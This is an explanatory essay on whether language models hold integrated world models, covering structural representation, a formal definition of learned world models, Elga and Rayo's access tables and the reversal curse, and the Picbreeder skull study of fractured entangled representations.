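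In a *structural representation*, relations among internal states mirror relations among the things they stand for. For example, the distances between a language model's activations for cities might represent the distances between the cities. But such correspondences are easy to find. We could pair any 50 neurons with 50 cities and call two neurons "linked" whenever their cities share a border. The links would match the borders perfectly, but only because we defined them that way.

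Even a natural relation among neurons might play no role in how the brain works. In an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, slight differences in color between a person's neurons happen to mirror some relation among things around that person. The colors still wouldn't represent that relation, because nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's color. In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), Shea therefore argues that an isomorphism, or match in structure, helps determine what internal states represent only if the system exploits it.

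Iwan Williams applies this requirement to language models in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (*Mind & Language*). He counts a structural correspondence as exploited when the model is sensitive to the internal relations and its success depends on how well they match the world.

As evidence of sensitivity, he cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick in which a model named a country's capital by adding a vector to its activation. The vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" also turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". This suggests the model relies on a relation that many pairs share, although adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases.

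It is harder to show that success depends on a match with the world, because a basic language model only continues text, and such a match may seem irrelevant to that task. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate the problem with an imaginary octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the islanders' messages well enough to impersonate one of them, but it has never seen a coconut and cannot connect the word to the thing.

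Williams replies that a model's task depends on its training. Following Shea, he counts an outcome as a success if the behavior was reinforced because it produced such outcomes. Ordinary pretraining reinforces likely continuations, whether or not they are true. Training on people's ratings can reinforce true answers because they are true, which gives a model a task that involves the world. But even a model with only pretraining might use facts as a step toward predicting text. For example, to imitate someone who is bad at geography, it could start from a country's real capital and then give a different city.

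He proposes an experiment to test which correspondence a model uses. Texts may pair "Australia" with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match the real capitals more closely, then adjust them to match the word statistics instead, and compare the effects on its performance. They should measure performance by how likely the outputs are as text if the model has only been pretrained, and by whether its answers are true if it was trained on human ratings.

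By this standard, Chen and colleagues' experiments with city coordinates are incomplete. They varied only the match with real geography, so they couldn't compare it with a match to word statistics. They also judged models that had only been pretrained by whether their answers were true. Williams concludes that language models could plausibly represent the world, but that showing they do requires ruling out explanations that refer only to text.

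### A definition of a learned world model

Li and colleagues state their definition of a world model mathematically. Let w be a state of the world and α the process that turns it into the network's input. The first part of the network, f₁, computes activations z from this input, and the second part, f₂, computes the output from z. The activations contain a world model if there are simple functions g and φ such that

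g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

Here φ(w) is a simplified description of the world, and g computes the same description from the activations. In one of their examples, a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had a single neuron that tracked whether the review was positive. In this case, φ is a person's judgment of the reviewer's mood, and g computes the mood from the neuron's activation.

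A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function h gives

h(x) = g(f₁(x))

for the inputs x. Inputs already contain such a picture more often than one might expect. Suppose a network receives successive readings of one quantity in a smooth system with n variables. By a theorem of Floris Takens, 2n + 1 readings are usually enough to reconstruct a distorted copy of the entire system. A network that seems to have discovered the hidden variables may only have kept what its input contained.

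The mood neuron also meets the causal condition, because researchers could make the network write positive or negative text by fixing the neuron's value. A world model that determined the whole output would be *causally complete*, but Li and colleagues think nobody is likely to find one inside ChatGPT. They also expect many networks to meet these equations only approximately, because the networks combine a world model with cruder rules.

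This definition covers the first three of the six conditions. The single function g requires a shared format, φ requires correspondence, and the causal condition requires use. The definition doesn't require access from different cues, joint revision or consistency. Li and colleagues also deliberately leave out how a network predicts the effects of actions, which it would have to do to answer questions about closed bridges.

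The gap is clearest in what they call a *local* world model, which works only for some states of the world or kinds of input. They speculate that this is the most we can hope to find in a general-purpose system. But a system could have two local world models that contradict each other, each learned and causal for its own inputs. The two models would be like Lewis's atlas, with one map for the street and another for the railroad. To define an integrated picture, we would also have to specify how local models connect where their subjects overlap.

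### One phone book or two

Elga and Rayo explain access with an example from the early 1980s, when computer hackers prized reverse phone books. A reverse phone book has the same listings as an ordinary one but orders them by number instead of by name. A hacker who has only a number can quickly find the person's name in the reverse book, but would have to go through the ordinary one listing by listing. With 100,000 listings, finding the number takes about 17 steps in the reverse book, by repeatedly halving the list, and about 50,000 on average in the ordinary one.

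Human memory can work the same way. In another of Elga and Rayo's examples, Jack immediately recalls that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H when he hears her name, but can't recall her name when asked who lives in 23-H. If we say he believes that she lives there, we wrongly predict that he can answer both questions, and if we say he doesn't, we wrongly predict that he can answer neither. Elga and Rayo therefore use an *access table* to describe a mind, listing the information available to it in each situation. Language models that show the reversal curse need to be described in the same way.

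An access table also distinguishes kinds of inconsistency. Suppose a witness confidently picks thin, bearded men from police lineups but helps an artist draw a fat, beardless face. A second witness does the reverse. Both are confused about the culprit's beard, but they will pick different men from a lineup. To describe what a language model gets wrong, we likewise need to say which questions lead to which answers. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) develops this idea into a decision theory that represents a single state of mind with a separate set of probabilities for each kind of choice.

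Access tables don't specify the mechanism that makes information available. Elga and Rayo borrow an analogy from Rohit Parikh, in which a customer who wants a book quickly may not care whether the seller takes it from a shelf or prints it on demand. Access to information can therefore be fragmented even when the information is stored in a unified form. The phone book example suggests a way to judge whether such information still counts as integrated.

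| What a person owns | Finding a number from a name | Finding a name from a number | After correcting a listing in one book |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary phone book | Fast | Slow | Both searches give the new information |
| An ordinary and a reverse phone book | Fast | Fast | One search still gives the old information |

The single phone book is better integrated for revision and the pair for access. The repaired models that Coda-Forno and colleagues studied seem closer to the pair, since they answered in both directions but apparently stored each direction separately. Unified storage is therefore part of what integration requires, and good access can hide a lack of unified storage. Slow access also matters less when more time is available. A person can read through the whole phone book, and a language model can sometimes reach a fact by writing out intermediate steps, though this helps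 less with the reversal curse.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* objects that limited access need not involve separate belief states. It starts from a machine described by Robert Stalnaker, in which one component determines whether a first number is odd or even and another does the same for a second number. Together their results determine whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine can't report this without a further component that compares them. The missing component explains the failure, so there is no need to divide the machine's information into rival pictures of the world.

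The paper applies the same idea to reasoning. A person may see that one formula implies a second and that the second implies a third, but miss that the first implies the third. Elga and Rayo's theory has trouble explaining this because it requires coherent probabilities within each situation, so if both steps are obvious in a situation, the conclusion should be too. A machine that transforms formulas one step at a time can show the same pattern, because it can verify each step and then run out of time on the longer chain. The paper suggests that Lewis, too, may not have worked out what his beliefs implied.

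Each explanation seems to fit some failures of neural networks. The transformer that Zhang and colleagues studied represented the bridge entity consistently but lacked a way to look up the second fact in its upper layers, much like Stalnaker's machine without its last component. Atlantis fits separate storage better, because the new cities were not on the surface formed by the others. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who also treats such failures as problems of access, calls storage in separate fragments "a crude simplification". An access table could look the same under either explanation, so deciding between them requires looking inside the network.

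### Correct output from a disorganized network

A network with orderly internal representations can give wrong answers, and a network can also give right answers when its representations are disorderly. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position and its distance from the center and outputs the pixel's color, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Nobody could display this for a language model.

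The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked from sets of 15, and an algorithm made new images by varying the networks that produced the chosen ones. Nobody set out to make the skull. Its ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a face. For the second network, the researchers kept the arrangement of neurons, started from random weights, and used ordinary gradient-based training to reproduce the skull.

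The pictures look identical, but the networks produce them differently. In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appears in early layers, and separate neurons handle features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network is a patchwork that becomes symmetric only in its last layer. Varying individual weights in the Picbreeder network could widen the mouth or make the skull wink while keeping it recognizable. In the trained network, it distorted the picture and usually broke the symmetry.

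Two networks can differ in this way even when their outputs are identical. Suppose the brightness of a pixel depends on its horizontal position x. One network computes 1 × |x|, with a single weight for both sides. Another uses two separate weights, both equal to 1, for positive and negative positions. The last two rows show the result of raising one weight to 1.5.

| Position | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
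|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both networks at first | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Single weight, after the change | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Separate weights, after the change | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |

Kumar and colleagues call the disorganized kind of network a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because it uses separate mechanisms where one would do, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent. They compare it to memorizing the answers to many multiplication problems instead of knowing how to multiply. In terms of the six conditions, the trained skull network gives consistent output for every input but fails joint revision.

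They hypothesize that large language models have the same problem. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals every time. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, though it could still be using separate mechanisms to count objects and animals. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the numbers at given positions in a list but could not do the same with the words of a sentence. They also cite work that found the Othello model updated its picture of the board partly with narrow rules about specific squares. This is a closer parallel to the skull, because researchers could read the board accurately from the model's activations.

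The skull is strong evidence that perfect output doesn't guarantee an organized network, but much weaker evidence about language models. The network was trained on only one picture, so its training did little to favor a general rule about faces. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, but they didn't test this. The failures of GPT-3 and GPT-4o were observed in only a few attempts each, and replacing words in a sentence is harder because the new words may have to fit the grammar. There is also evidence on the other side, such as the shared mechanism for addition that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1.

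### Whether structure or behavior should decide

One position is that a system's behavior determines whether its knowledge is integrated. We want integrated knowledge so that a system can answer new questions and adjust to new facts, and internal structure that never affects its answers doesn't help with either. Lepori and colleagues found accurate grids in models' activations, but the models could barely use them for a new task. Access tables suit this position because they can be used to compare systems with entirely different internal structures.

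The weakness of a behavioral criterion is that tests cover only some of the possible questions. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored list of move sequences, and that crediting such a program with a model of the game would be unhelpful. They add that the real dispute is often whether good performance will continue beyond the current test. The two skull networks pose a harder problem, because even testing every possible input can't distinguish them.

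Someone who judges integration by behavior can reply that the networks do behave differently once someone changes their weights or trains them on a new picture. This is a good reply, but it counts what a system would do after being altered as part of its behavior, so a set of correct answers is no longer enough to establish integration.

Another position is that structure is partial evidence of integration. If a model's answers about French places depend on a shared direction for "in France", that is a better reason to expect a correct answer about the next French place than a list of correct answers would be. The objection is that the model may not use the structure, or may use it for only one task, as with the distances to Atlantis. The evidence is therefore stronger when a single intervention on the structure changes the answers to several kinds of question.

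Beckmann and colleagues suggest replacing the question "does it have a world model?" with a study of *world modeling*, meaning the various capacities by which a network represents its surroundings and uses those representations. Their taxi model learned which moves were legal and the direction of the destination before it learned to locate itself precisely. A single yes-or-no answer about such a network would be misleading at most points in its training. Each capacity also comes in degrees, since a model can succeed at it for some streets and fail for others.

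Splitting has a drawback, however, because Egan's warning about very small fragments applies equally to very narrow capacities. Elga and Rayo face the same problem when they decide which situations get their own row in an access table. They make the rows fine enough to account for as much of the subject's behavior as possible, but coarse enough to give a systematic description.

Integration is also partly a relation between capacities, so scoring each capacity separately can miss it. Someone with two phone books, one sorted by name and the other by number, would get full marks for finding both numbers and names. To detect that the books store their entries separately, we would have to correct a listing in one and then look it up in the other. Park's experiment with Atlantis was an equivalent test for a neural network.
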